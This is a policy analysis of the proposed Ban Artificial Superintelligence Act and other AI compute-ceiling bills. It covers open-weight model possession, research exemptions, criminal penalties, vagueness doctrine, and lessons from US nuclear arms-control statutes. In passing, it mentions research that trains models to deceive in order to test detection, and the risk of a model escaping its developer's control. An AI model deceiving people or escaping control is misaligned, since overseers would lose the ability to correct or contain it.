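The permanent ban raises a different problem for people who have downloaded a model. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the ban would forbid owning or funding superintelligence, or any system with "precursor" characteristics such as the ability to improve biological weapon designs. If officials decided that a downloadable model had such a characteristic, everyone with a copy would possess a banned system. The law could give them a grace period to delete their copies.

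Legislatures often exempt property that people already own from new bans. The 1994 assault weapons ban, for example, let owners keep the rifles they had. This works less well for open-weight models because copying one costs almost nothing, so exempting existing copies in practice exempts unlimited new ones. But a ban on possession would be nearly impossible to enforce against copies on private computers. A drafter can instead aim the law at companies that host a banned model for others, since they are few and keep records.

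The pause would also need a rule for foreign models. If a Chinese company published the weights of a new model during the pause, an American cloud company could argue that the model was no longer "unreleased" and offer it to customers. American developers would then lose business to a competitor that the pause did not bind. The statute could prevent this by covering any model first released in any country after a fixed date.

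### Research and government use

Most university researchers do not train models with anywhere near 10^25 FLOP, but many experiment on larger open-weight models. Some alter the weights to find out which part of a model produces a behaviour, and others train a model to deceive to test ways of detecting deception. Both kinds of work modify a covered system, and both could help a regulator write the safety rules that must be in place before the pause can end.

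An exemption for "safety research" would be easy to abuse. Training on human ratings of a model's answers, for instance, began partly as research into making AI follow human wishes and became one of the methods that made chatbots commercially useful. Conditions that an inspector can check are safer than a test of the researchers' purpose. The statute could require researchers to register the project, stay within a compute cap and keep the modified model off the market.

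Outside testers also need access to unreleased models. The FRONTIER Act allows this because its definition of "deploy" excludes any sharing whose primary purpose is "developing or evaluating" the model. A ceiling should copy only the "evaluating" part of that exception, because "developing" could cover a commercial partner that helped build the product.

The federal government may be exempt from a ban even without a written exemption. The bill described in the sponsors' announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, would forbid any "person or entity" to develop or deploy superintelligence. Courts presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government itself unless Congress shows otherwise, but whether "entity" does is less settled. The Defense Department could therefore claim that the ban does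 not apply to it, though a company that trained a model for the department probably could not. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, expressly excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk.

The argument for a military exemption is that rival armed forces will not observe an American statute. But a military model that escapes its developer's control is as dangerous as a civilian one, and a company could avoid the ceiling by moving its largest project under a defence contract. One compromise would let the armed forces use and adapt existing models freely but require the president to approve each training run above the ceiling and notify the intelligence committees of Congress.

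### The first day and the last

A delay between enactment and the start of a ceiling gives developers time to adjust, but it also lets them rush to finish runs that the ceiling would prohibit. In a 90-day delay, Colossus 2 could perform about 4.7 × 10^27 operations, roughly nine times the total used to train Grok 4. If the ceiling applied immediately, developers would have to abandon runs that were lawful when they began. The Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal at the time, but Congress can make it a crime to continue a run after the law takes effect. Congress could also discourage a rush by barring the release of any model whose training run crossed the limit after the bill was introduced.

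A threshold that triggers duties is easier to apply to existing models, because their developers can still carry out those duties. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety plan covering all their frontier models within a year of enactment or 90 days of first qualifying as large developers, whichever is later. If officials changed a threshold, the new one would apply only to obligations that arose after the change took effect.

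The end of the pause is harder to fix, because it depends on the department being "fully staffed", as Scripps News also reports. Filling the posts could take years, even if no president left them empty to prolong the pause. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013, because a group of senators refused to accept any nominee until Congress changed the bureau's structure. A court can order an agency to write overdue rules, but it cannot make a president nominate a secretary or the Senate confirm one.

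If the department were never completed, the pause would become a permanent ceiling with nobody to adjust it each year. The ceiling would be both too loose and too strict. If training became ten times as efficient each year, developers could lawfully train models more capable than Grok 4 within two years, while the hospital still could not fine-tune a model from 2024.

A fixed end date would avoid this, but anyone who obstructed the department until then would benefit. Naming a substitute regulator would be better. For example, if the new department had not published its rules within 18 months, the Department of Energy could start reviewing applications under standards written into the statute. The ceiling would stay in force, and companies could still apply.

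### Prison, industry bans and dissolution

The bill's heaviest penalty is a prison sentence of up to 20 years. The sponsors' announcement applies it to "persons" in general, but Tom's Guide reports that it covers only certain company decision-makers and people unaffiliated with a company, and only if they act recklessly. HK01 reports that employees who are not decision-makers would face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The boundary between decision-makers and other employees therefore matters a great deal to a research manager who can extend a training run without asking an executive. A workable definition of a decision-maker would be anyone with authority to start or stop the run.

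Companies would face what the bill's sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. American companies normally hold state charters, often from Delaware, but the bill would also require advanced AI developers to obtain a federal charter, which the government could revoke. Companies could also have to surrender their technology for destruction and forfeit related assets.

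| Measure | Consequences include | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Up to 20 years in prison; ten-year industry ban; dissolution and forfeiture | Recklessness, for prison |
| S. 5616 (lapsed) | Up to ten years in prison for releasing a prohibited model | Knowledge |
| S. 2938 | Fine of at least $1 million a day | None stated |
| FRONTIER Act | Orders suspending or restricting a model; loss of a verifier's licence | None for an order, which depends on the model's risk |

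The text of S. 2938 on congress.wiki sets no maximum fine, but the minimum comes to $365 million a year, about two and a half times the earlier cost estimate for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A rich company might accept that as a business expense, while a small one would go bankrupt within weeks. The best argument for including prison sentences is that they are harder to treat as an expense.

According to Scripps News, Sanders told reporters that the penalties follow the laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years in prison, more than the AI bill's 20-year maximum, which matches the maximum for a separate crime of helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme. Both nuclear crimes require the person to act knowingly or wilfully. The AI bill would imprison people for recklessness,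 and people are much more likely to misjudge a training run than to develop a nuclear weapon unknowingly.

Dissolution is also risky because a successful appeal cannot reverse it. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing an investigation into the energy company Enron. The firm, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, lost its clients and collapsed. Three years later the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had not required jurors to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong. Dissolving a company like Google over an AI offence would also close services unrelated to training models. A court could instead order the company to sell its AI business, and delay destroying any weights until the appeals were over.

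### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's liberty without due process of law. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), which concerned a similar limit on the states, the Supreme Court said that a criminal law must let ordinary people understand what it prohibits and must not encourage arbitrary enforcement. The Court struck down a California law that required people stopped by the police to show "credible and reliable" identification, because it let each officer decide what identification met that standard.

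A ceiling of 10^25 operations with a clear counting rule should pass this test. The word "modify" is less certain to pass, since it could include changing the instructions a company gives a model before each conversation. The end of the pause is also a problem, because the same training run could be a crime one day and lawful the next, and a developer cannot tell from the phrase "fully staffed" when that change happens. The department could solve this by publishing the date in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

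The superintelligence ban is much more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down a sentencing provision covering crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury" because judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime and guess how risky it was. A judge deciding whether a model had "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity" might have to do something similar. But the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. The ban would therefore be safer if it relied on what a particular model did in named tests.

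Loose wording does not always make a criminal law invalid. American competition law punishes agreements that unreasonably restrain trade with up to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *Nash v. United States* (1913), reasoning that the law often requires people to judge matters of degree. Defenders of a broad AI ban can rely on *Nash*, but their case is weaker in one respect, because judges have gradually worked out over a century which business agreements are crimes, and nobody has done this for superintelligence.

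Criminal penalties also lead courts to read vague terms more narrowly. Under the rule of lenity, a court that cannot otherwise resolve an ambiguity in a criminal law adopts the reading that favours the defendant. In *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms* (1992), the Supreme Court applied the rule to a firearms tax in a refund suit, because the same definition also carried criminal penalties. If Congress attached a 20-year prison sentence to a loose definition of "advanced AI system", a court might read the definition narrowly even in a civil case, and the regulator could lose some of its power to inspect borderline systems.

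### What a state of mind requirement can do

Recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The hospital would not be reckless if it had no reason to think that Llama 3.1 405B was above the limit, but it might be if an employee had read the published total. An engineer who records 35 per cent utilisation while the monitor shows 45 per cent would be at much greater risk of conviction.

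Courts sometimes require proof of knowledge even when a statute does not expressly do so. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man was charged with possessing an unregistered machine gun, a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, because his rifle could fire automatically. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the rifle could do this, partly because the possible sentence was so severe. A drafter should still state the requirement in the statute, because a developer deciding whether to start a training run cannot wait for a court to infer it.

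A state of mind requirement helps less when the prohibition itself is unclear. A developer can knowingly risk a training run passing 10^25 operations, because the number of operations can be checked. If the limit instead depends on comparing a model with people, even a developer who assesses the model honestly cannot tell which people a court will choose for the comparison.

### Advance rulings and safe harbours

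An advance ruling lets a company ask whether something it plans to do is lawful. Under American anti-bribery law, the attorney general must answer such a request within 30 days, and if the answer is favourable, courts presume that the conduct was legal unless prosecutors prove otherwise. A developer could ask whether a planned merger of two models would cross the ceiling. During the Sanders and Casar pause, however, the department that ought to answer might not exist, so the bill should give the job to an existing agency from the first day.

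A safe harbour goes further by describing conduct that will not be punished. The FRONTIER Act contains one for the private organisations that would verify developers' safety measures. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, but not if the verifier had reported the fault and the developer failed to fix it. Employees of AI companies need similar protection, so that an engineer who discovers that a run has passed the limit can report it without risking a ten-year industry ban.

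A penalty clause could combine these protections:

> (a) A person commits an offence by starting or continuing a training run while knowing that its total exceeds or will exceed the ceiling, or while consciously disregarding a substantial risk of this.
>
> (b) A person does not commit this offence by following a written ruling that the regulator gave on accurate facts, or if the person's highest reasonable estimate, supported by logs from the run, stays below the ceiling.
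>
> (c) The regulator may order anyone to stop a run that it reasonably believes to be above the ceiling, even if paragraph (b) applies. A person who knowingly disobeys the order commits an offence.

Paragraph (b) protects only developers who leave a margin for error in their estimates. Paragraph (c) prevents them from relying on the safe harbour to continue, since an honest mistake can still produce a dangerous model. The same approach would suit the superintelligence ban. An order naming one model and one activity gives the developer much clearer notice than a general definition, so Congress could reserve prison for disobeying such orders. However, a developer working in secret might finish the model before anyone knew to issue an order.

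### The critics and the sponsors

ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, opposed the bill on 3 September, three weeks before its introduction. It argues that advanced AI already brings benefits while many of the worst risks are speculative, and that safety research should proceed alongside more capable systems. It adds that China will not stop because the United States does. Sanders answers in the Los Angeles Times that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that the United States could do the same with China.

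The objection about China is most serious if the pause is long. The best closed models have a four-month lead over open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. A one-year pause would be more than enough to erase that lead if the open-weight developers kept improving at the same rate. They might slow down without new American models to learn from, but the bill offers no protection if they don't, because its pause would apply even if no foreign government agreed to pause too.

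Other critics accept part of the bill. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) supports a new agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, but he considers a permanent, unilateral ban excessive.

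The sponsors reply that gentler methods have already failed. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay development if their models outpaced their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Casar told reporters that no other industry sets its own tolerance for risk in this way. That is a good argument for a binding limit, but a limit could be binding without this bill's penalties or a pause that might never end.

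## What happened when Congress wrote arms-control terms into statute

Sanders wants the United States to negotiate AI limits with China, but his bill would set an American limit before any talks began. Presidents of both parties have complained that laws of this kind leave diplomats with less to offer in negotiations. Congress has still passed several such laws on nuclear weapons and missile defences. Five of them show how exact terms, loose terms and automatic penalties worked in practice.

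| Statute | What it fixed exactly | What it left open | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson amendment, 1972 | Nothing | The numbers and types of weapon in a later treaty | Agreements with equal totals in 1974 and 1979 |
| Glenn amendment, 1977 | Penalties for a nuclear test | Very little | India and Pakistan tested in 1998; Congress soon added waivers |
| Nuclear testing law, 1992 | A ban after 30 September 1996, ending if another country tested | The terms of a test-ban treaty | A treaty that month; no American tests for decades |
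| Low-yield weapons ban, 1993 | Five kilotons | Which research "could lead to" a weapon | Repeal in 2003 |
| Section 235, 1996 | 3,500 kilometres and 5 kilometres per second | Any other terms that the Senate or Congress approved | Agreements in 1997 with the same figures, which never took effect |

### A missile-speed limit during talks with Russia

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against strategic missiles, which carry nuclear warheads between continents. They could still build defences against shorter-range "theatre" missiles, as long as they did not give those defences the ability to stop strategic ones. But the treaty did not define exactly where theatre defence ended and strategic defence began.

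The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that, on one reading of the treaty, any missile with a range above 1,400 kilometres was strategic, because a companion agreement in 1972 had covered a Soviet submarine missile with that range. By the 1990s China had a theatre missile that could fly 3,500 kilometres, so an American defence against it might break the treaty.

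In talks that began in 1993, the Clinton administration proposed that the treaty cover only defences with a demonstrated ability to destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. The Chinese missile reached about that speed, and modern strategic missiles reached at least 7. Russia wanted to set the target speed at 3 kilometres per second and the target range at 3,500 kilometres, and to limit the interceptor's speed. It also wanted to cover systems that might be able to stop its missiles, even if nobody had tested them against such a target.

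American negotiators offered some limits on interceptor speed in 1994. After Republicans won control of Congress that November, 22 Republican senators told Clinton in a letter that such limits would extend the treaty to theatre defences. The administration then reportedly returned to its original position.

The House went further in its defence bill for fiscal year 1996, which declared that the treaty did not apply to a missile defence until it was flight-tested against a missile with a range above 3,500 kilometres or a speed above 5 kilometres per second. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1995) objected that the bill infringed on the president's authority in foreign relations. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House wording would have left no reason to continue the talks, since any other result would have conflicted with American law. The Senate instead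 used the same figures to decide which agreements needed its approval.

The bill that reached Clinton in December 1995 also required a national missile defence by 2003. In his *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval the National Defense Authorization Act* (1995), he wrote that the requirement would put the country on a "collision course with the ABM Treaty" and endanger two treaties that cut nuclear warheads. He added that the missile defence provisions would jeopardise the talks on theatre defences. Congress removed the 2003 requirement, and Clinton signed a new version in February 1996. In his *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1996* (1996), he welcomed that change and did not mention the range and speed figures.

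Those figures are in section 235, part of the *Ballistic Missile Defense Act of 1995* (1996). The section is much softer than the House version. It presents the line between the two kinds of defence as the "sense of Congress", an opinion with no legal force. Its binding part barred the Defense Department from spending that year's money to implement an agreement that drew such a line or restricted American theatre defences. The ban exempted any part of an agreement that followed the statutory figures, and any agreement approved as a treaty or by law. Congress acknowledged that its standard was based on "current technology".

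In September 1997 the United States and Russia agreed not to test theatre defences against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. They did not limit interceptor speed, but each country had to judge for itself whether systems with interceptors faster than 3 kilometres per second complied with the treaty. In return, Russia got a ban on space-based theatre interceptors.

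The statute probably wasn't the source of these figures. The United States proposed the speed figure and Russia proposed the range, and the two sides had agreed on both for slower interceptors in November 1995, before section 235 became law. Pressure from Congress may have mattered more on interceptor speed, since the administration stopped offering a limit after the Republicans complained and Russia eventually settled without one.

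The figures also gave the administration an argument for avoiding the Senate. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (1996) advised that Congress can pass an ordinary law authorising a president to change an arms treaty, if the other parties agree. The administration suggested that section 235 had already authorised an agreement based on the figures in that section. Spring (1997), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run on the ABM Treaty*, replied that the draft agreement also sorted interceptors by speed, which the statute did not mention. The administration gave way in March 1997 and promised to submit the agreements to the Senate. It never did, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

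Some arms-control specialists objected to the figures because an interceptor that can hit a target moving at 5 kilometres per second is still of some use against one moving at 7. The line would therefore have allowed defences with some ability against strategic missiles. A limit on AI capabilities has the same weakness if it covers only abilities a system has shown in a test, because the developer can avoid the test.

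### The ban on weapons below five kilotons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Air Force became interested in very small nuclear weapons that could destroy underground bunkers. Congress responded in 1993 by banning research and development "which could lead to the production" of a new nuclear weapon of less than five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives*, the House Armed Services Committee argued that such weapons would blur the distinction between conventional and nuclear war. It also argued that developing them would undercut American efforts to negotiate a test ban and to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons. The ban did not cover work on testing devices, on the safety and reliability of existing weapons, or on preventing proliferation.

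The law's five-kiloton threshold was clear but poorly placed. George Miller, a former senior weapons official at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said that most designs that would greatly reduce unintended damage had yields above five kilotons. The laboratories could therefore legally study a six-kiloton weapon for destroying bunkers.

The words "could lead to" caused more trouble because someone could argue that a paper study, a computer model or an experiment with metals might lead to a weapon. In 1999 the Energy Department's general counsel advised that the legality of any such work was "highly fact dependent". A year later, Congress had to state expressly that the department could do limited research for a study of deeply buried targets.

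In 2003, President George W. Bush's administration asked Congress to repeal the ban. It argued that the law had a "chilling effect" on scientists and made it harder to prepare for new threats. Supporters of repeal added that no other country had such a ban and that American restraint had little influence on others. They pointed out that India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 even though the United States had signed the test-ban treaty in 1996. Senator Dianne Feinstein and other opponents feared that research would lead to production and that other countries would respond with weapons of their own.

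Congress repealed the ban that November but prohibited engineering development of a low-yield weapon without specific congressional authorisation. That limit was much easier to apply, because the government had divided weapons work into numbered phases since 1953 and development engineering was phase three. Senator Jack Reed had proposed keeping a ban on work from that phase onward. Under either version, a project would have needed an act of Congress to go ahead, but under Reed's the administration would have had to ask Congress to lift a prohibition.

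Congress loosened the control again in 2018. The new rule, which appears in a note beside the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, requires the energy secretary only to request funding specifically for the weapon's development. That year, the Trump administration planned to modify some submarine warheads to have a low yield, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New Nuclear Warheads*. The Navy had deployed them by early 2020.

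The 1993 ban probably did not hold back any weapon the government wanted to build. The United States designed no new warhead of any size in the decade after 1993. Soon after the repeal, the head of its nuclear weapons agency said there was no list of low-yield weapons "we're thirsting to develop". The ban's clearest effect was legal doubt about studies that Congress later said it wanted.

The House version of Sanders and Casar's bill could create similar doubt, because it would reportedly restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. Judging by the 2003 law, it may be better to set the limit at a stage that engineers already recognise. For AI, this could be the start of a training run whose planned compute exceeds a stated number.

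### Automatic sanctions on India and Pakistan

The Glenn amendment, adopted in 1977, cuts off American foreign aid to a country that detonates a nuclear device, unless the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises it as a nuclear power. Congress later added penalties such as a ban on American bank loans to the country's government. The president could delay the sanctions briefly but could not lift them without Congress. Congress wanted to deter tests by making the punishment certain.

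The sanctions took effect as intended in 1998, but they had not deterred India or Pakistan from testing. Hathaway records in *Confrontation and Retreat* that Clinton imposed them on India on 13 May, two days after its first test that month. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May, and Clinton imposed similar sanctions on it on 30 May.

Earlier laws had reduced America's leverage over Pakistan. The Pressler amendment of 1985 allowed most aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. President George H. W. Bush could not certify this in 1990, so the aid stopped, though Congress exempted most economic aid in 1995. When American officials tried to persuade Pakistan not to follow India in May 1998, they had little military aid to threaten to withdraw, and Clinton could not restore what had been cut on his own authority.

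The sanctions also hurt Americans. Wheat farmers feared losing their Pakistani customers, and in July Congress exempted credit for food exports. In October it let the president waive many of the other sanctions for a year, but not those on military aid, military sales or exports with both civilian and military uses. A 1999 law removed the time limit on the waiver power and extended it to those three categories. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining test-related sanctions in September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help after the attacks on New York and Washington.

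The waivers let American diplomats offer sanctions relief. Clinton eased some sanctions in late 1998, after both countries announced they would stop testing. But a waiver can make a limit meaningless. President Jimmy Carter found in 1979 that Pakistan was building a secret uranium enrichment plant in violation of another law, the Symington amendment. Pakistan nevertheless received American aid under presidential waivers from 1982 to 1990, while its weapons programme continued.

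If Congress punished countries that trained AI models above a ceiling, it could avoid both problems by letting the president suspend part of the penalty for a fixed period in return for specific steps, such as admitting inspectors.

### A date for the last nuclear test

In 1992 Congress suspended American nuclear tests for nine months. The same law allowed up to 15 tests after that, mainly for safety and reliability, and banned underground tests after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. It also required the president to produce a plan for achieving an international test ban by the same deadline. President George H. W. Bush signed the spending bill that contained these limits, but objected that they could prevent tests needed to keep the weapons safe and reliable.

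President Clinton extended the suspension of nuclear testing and never used the 15 tests the statute allowed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, six days before the statutory deadline. The Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has not entered into force, but the United States conducted no nuclear explosions for at least 25 years after the treaty opened.

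The statute was only one of the causes. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in 1991 and France had done so in April 1992, and the end of the Cold War had reduced the demand for new weapons. But the date gave American negotiators a deadline and meant that supporters of testing would have to persuade Congress to change the law. The terms were also unlikely to become outdated, because better technology does not change what counts as a nuclear explosion, although it does change how much a developer can achieve with 10^25 FLOP.

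Congress also provided that the ban on nuclear testing "is lifted" if a foreign state conducts a test after the deadline. India did so in May 1998, which ended the ban after less than 20 months, although the clause remains in the U.S. Code. American presidents continued the suspension as policy. The 1992 ban was no longer in force when Trump announced in October 2025 that he had ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons again.

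The exception was too broad, because a test by a country with a small arsenal ended the ban permanently, even if every other country continued to refrain from testing. A similar exception in a training ceiling would be even riskier, because foreign developers can hide training runs more easily than governments can hide large nuclear explosions. A rumour might be enough to start an argument that the ceiling had ended. The statute could instead require a published finding that a foreign developer had exceeded the limit, and allow only a temporary suspension.

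### The Jackson amendment's aim without numbers

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a five-year freeze on their numbers of missile launchers. It allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054. The Nixon administration accepted this gap because the United States had more bombers and warheads. Senator Henry Jackson worried that a permanent treaty would keep the same imbalance.

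Nixon asked Congress to approve the agreement by joint resolution, which he signed on 30 September, according to the Office of Legal Counsel. Jackson's amendment to that resolution asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental strategic forces than the Soviet Union. The amendment set no numbers or deadline and did not specify which weapons the totals should include. Opponents, including Senator William Fulbright, thought it would cast doubt on the agreement Congress was approving. They also argued that equal totals made little sense for two forces with such different weapons.

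Later presidents nevertheless pursued the aim of equal limits. In 1974, Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed that each country could have 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. The SALT II treaty, which Carter signed in 1979, also set equal totals. The word "intercontinental" had helped the American position because it excluded American aircraft in Europe that Soviet negotiators had wanted to count.

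But equality did not require either side to reduce its forces much. The 1974 limits were close to what each country already had, and Jackson criticised them as too high. He also opposed SALT II, which the Senate never approved. Because the aim was loose, diplomats had room to reach an agreement, but Jackson had little control over its terms. If a statute set only "equal AI limits" with China as its aim, the two countries could likewise agree to matching ceilings too high to prevent anything.

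### Bargaining room and leverage

Presidents since George Washington have worried that Congress would weaken their bargaining position. Washington stopped consulting the Senate before negotiations partly because he feared that its involvement would compromise sensitive positions, according to Ericson's *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty* (1988). Ronald Reagan vetoed a defence bill in August 1988 on related grounds. According to Government Executive, he objected that cuts to missile defence and the retirement of two missile submarines would weaken American leverage with the Soviet Union. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Vetoes of Annual Defense Authorization Bills* reports that Congress removed the contested provisions and Reagan signed a second bill the next month.

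The Glenn amendment is the strongest evidence for this criticism, because Clinton had little to offer until Congress added waivers. The House version of section 235 might have done similar damage by settling the main question while diplomats were still discussing it. The enacted version did much less harm because it allowed any agreement that the Senate or Congress approved.

Defenders reply that a legislature's refusal can help its diplomats, because they can tell the other side that the legislature would never approve a further concession. This is consistent with the talks on missile defences, where Russia eventually dropped its demand for a general limit on interceptor speed, and with the equal totals of 1974. In both cases Congress described a result it would not accept and left many of the other terms to negotiators, whereas the Glenn amendment prescribed the whole response.

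The Glenn amendment was credible because punishment was certain, but India and Pakistan were willing to accept it. The 1992 testing law is better evidence that credibility matters, because it restricted the United States itself. American diplomats could ask other countries to give up nuclear tests while their own government was preparing to do the same.

### Changing facts and a check on the president

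Congress can also fix a term before anyone knows which number will matter. The five-kiloton limit is the clearest example among these statutes, and the export limit on computer speed is another. The testing law avoided this problem because it banned an event rather than a level of performance. The section 235 figures did last until the 1997 agreements, which included them, but those agreements came less than two years after Congress enacted the figures.

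The Senate can avoid setting terms too early by waiting until diplomats finish negotiating a treaty, then attaching conditions to its approval. Ericson found that the Senate had required changes to nearly 300 treaties since 1794. Congress cannot wait in this way to set a domestic training ceiling if the ceiling is meant to stop companies before a treaty exists.

A foreign nuclear test automatically triggered sanctions under the Glenn amendment and ended the American ban under the testing law. The low-yield ban had no such trigger, so critics could fairly complain that it didn't account for new threats, though Congress could repeal it and eventually did. Automatic responses spare Congress another vote, but they work well only if the drafter correctly predicts what the other side will do.

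Some legislators want detailed statutes because they do not trust presidents to consult them. Mortsolf's *Revisiting the Legislative Veto Issue* describes how Congress took the power to block large arms sales in 1974, after Senator Gaylord Nelson complained that sales to Persian Gulf countries had gone ahead without congressional or public debate. President Ford later objected to congressional review of individual sales. George Shultz, who became secretary of state in 1982, preferred laws that gave the executive branch "substantive guidance" and let Congress oversee the results.

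Section 235 supports the argument for a check on the president. Its funding ban gave Congress a way to contest the administration's initial position that its agreements with Russia did not need Senate approval. But the administration also used the section's figures to claim that it already had permission. A statute that sets numbers for negotiations should therefore state whether meeting them is enough for approval or only the minimum requirement.

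Congress can also demand information without dictating an agreement's terms. The *Ballistic Missile Defense Act* required the defence secretary to send two committees, normally within 30 days, a copy of each certification that a theatre missile defence system complied with the ABM Treaty. If the department used a standard other than the one in section 235, it also had to explain how that choice would affect the system's cost, schedule and performance.

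## Fitting a national limit to an international agreement

An American ceiling would bind developers in the United States, but Chinese developers could keep training larger models. Congress could act first anyway, pass a ceiling that takes effect only once China accepts the same terms, or set no ceiling and tell diplomats what to ask for. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrict American companies regardless of what other countries did. A House bill from Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley of California, announced in September 2026, would open talks with China.

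### Acting before other countries

At a Washington conference that month, Casar said American guardrails would show China "that we're serious about getting to a deal", MeriTalk reports. He also said a pause at the American frontier would slow China too, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told the same conference that expecting China to follow an American limit was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous".

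Casar's point about Chinese models is partly right. Distillation helps a developer catch up more than it helps it overtake, so Chinese companies would still catch up but would then lose some momentum. MIRI, which wants a worldwide ban, estimates in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Those are estimates of the time needed to match existing models, not to build a superintelligence. The value of a six-month delay depends on how dangerous the next model would be and what diplomats could achieve in the meantime.

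Congress could reduce the disadvantage of acting first by giving the ceiling an end date, as it did with the nine-month suspension of nuclear tests in 1992. But China might wait for that date to pass.

### A ceiling that waits

Congress has long made laws that depend on what a foreign government does. In 1810, when Britain and France were both seizing American merchant ships, it offered that if either country stopped, the United States would cut off trade with the other. Napoleon's foreign minister wrote that France would stop. President James Madison accepted the letter as proof, and restrictions on British trade came back into force, but the French went on seizing ships. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of law in *The Brig Aurora* (1813), so a ceiling conditional on China's actions would probably be constitutional. Madison's mistake shows why the condition should be defined carefully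 and why a Chinese promise shouldn't be enough to meet it. The statute could require a binding Chinese ceiling no higher than the American one, comparable counting rules, and inspectors already working in the largest data centres.

The drafter also has to decide which countries must join. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could take effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had joined, so a few small states could not hold it up. If a similar test were based on AI chips, countries with nine-tenths of the chips could join without China, the country that matters most. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI attributed only about 1.1 million to China. The statute should therefore name China as well as set a required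 share of chips.

The main objection to waiting for an international agreement is that it lets China decide whether the United States has a ceiling at all. Congress can partly address this by delaying only the ceiling. Duties to keep training logs, register large clusters and admit inspectors could start immediately, and American officials would then have a working system to show China.

### A ceiling that lapses

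A statute can also release American developers from a limit if another country violates the agreement. The nuclear testing law of 1992 did this too broadly, since one Indian test permanently ended the American ban. A narrower clause could make the release proportional to the violation. For example, if a Chinese company trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP under a shared ceiling of 10^25, the president could raise the American ceiling to 3 × 10^25 for six months.

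Whether the ceiling should let American companies respond to Chinese advances depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. Someone who fears a Chinese military advantage will want companies to be able to respond, but someone who fears that developers will lose control of any sufficiently capable system will see the response as another chance for the same disaster to happen.

A drafter should be especially wary of a clause that ends the ceiling when the treaty ends, because a president who disliked the ceiling could then remove it by withdrawing from the treaty. Presidents claim the power to withdraw from treaties without Congress's approval. Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan that way, and the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) without ruling on whether he had the power.

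### What the two bills ask of diplomats

According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, work with allies and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Roll Call reports that the bill would require the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. Neither account mentions a number or a deadline that diplomats would have to secure.

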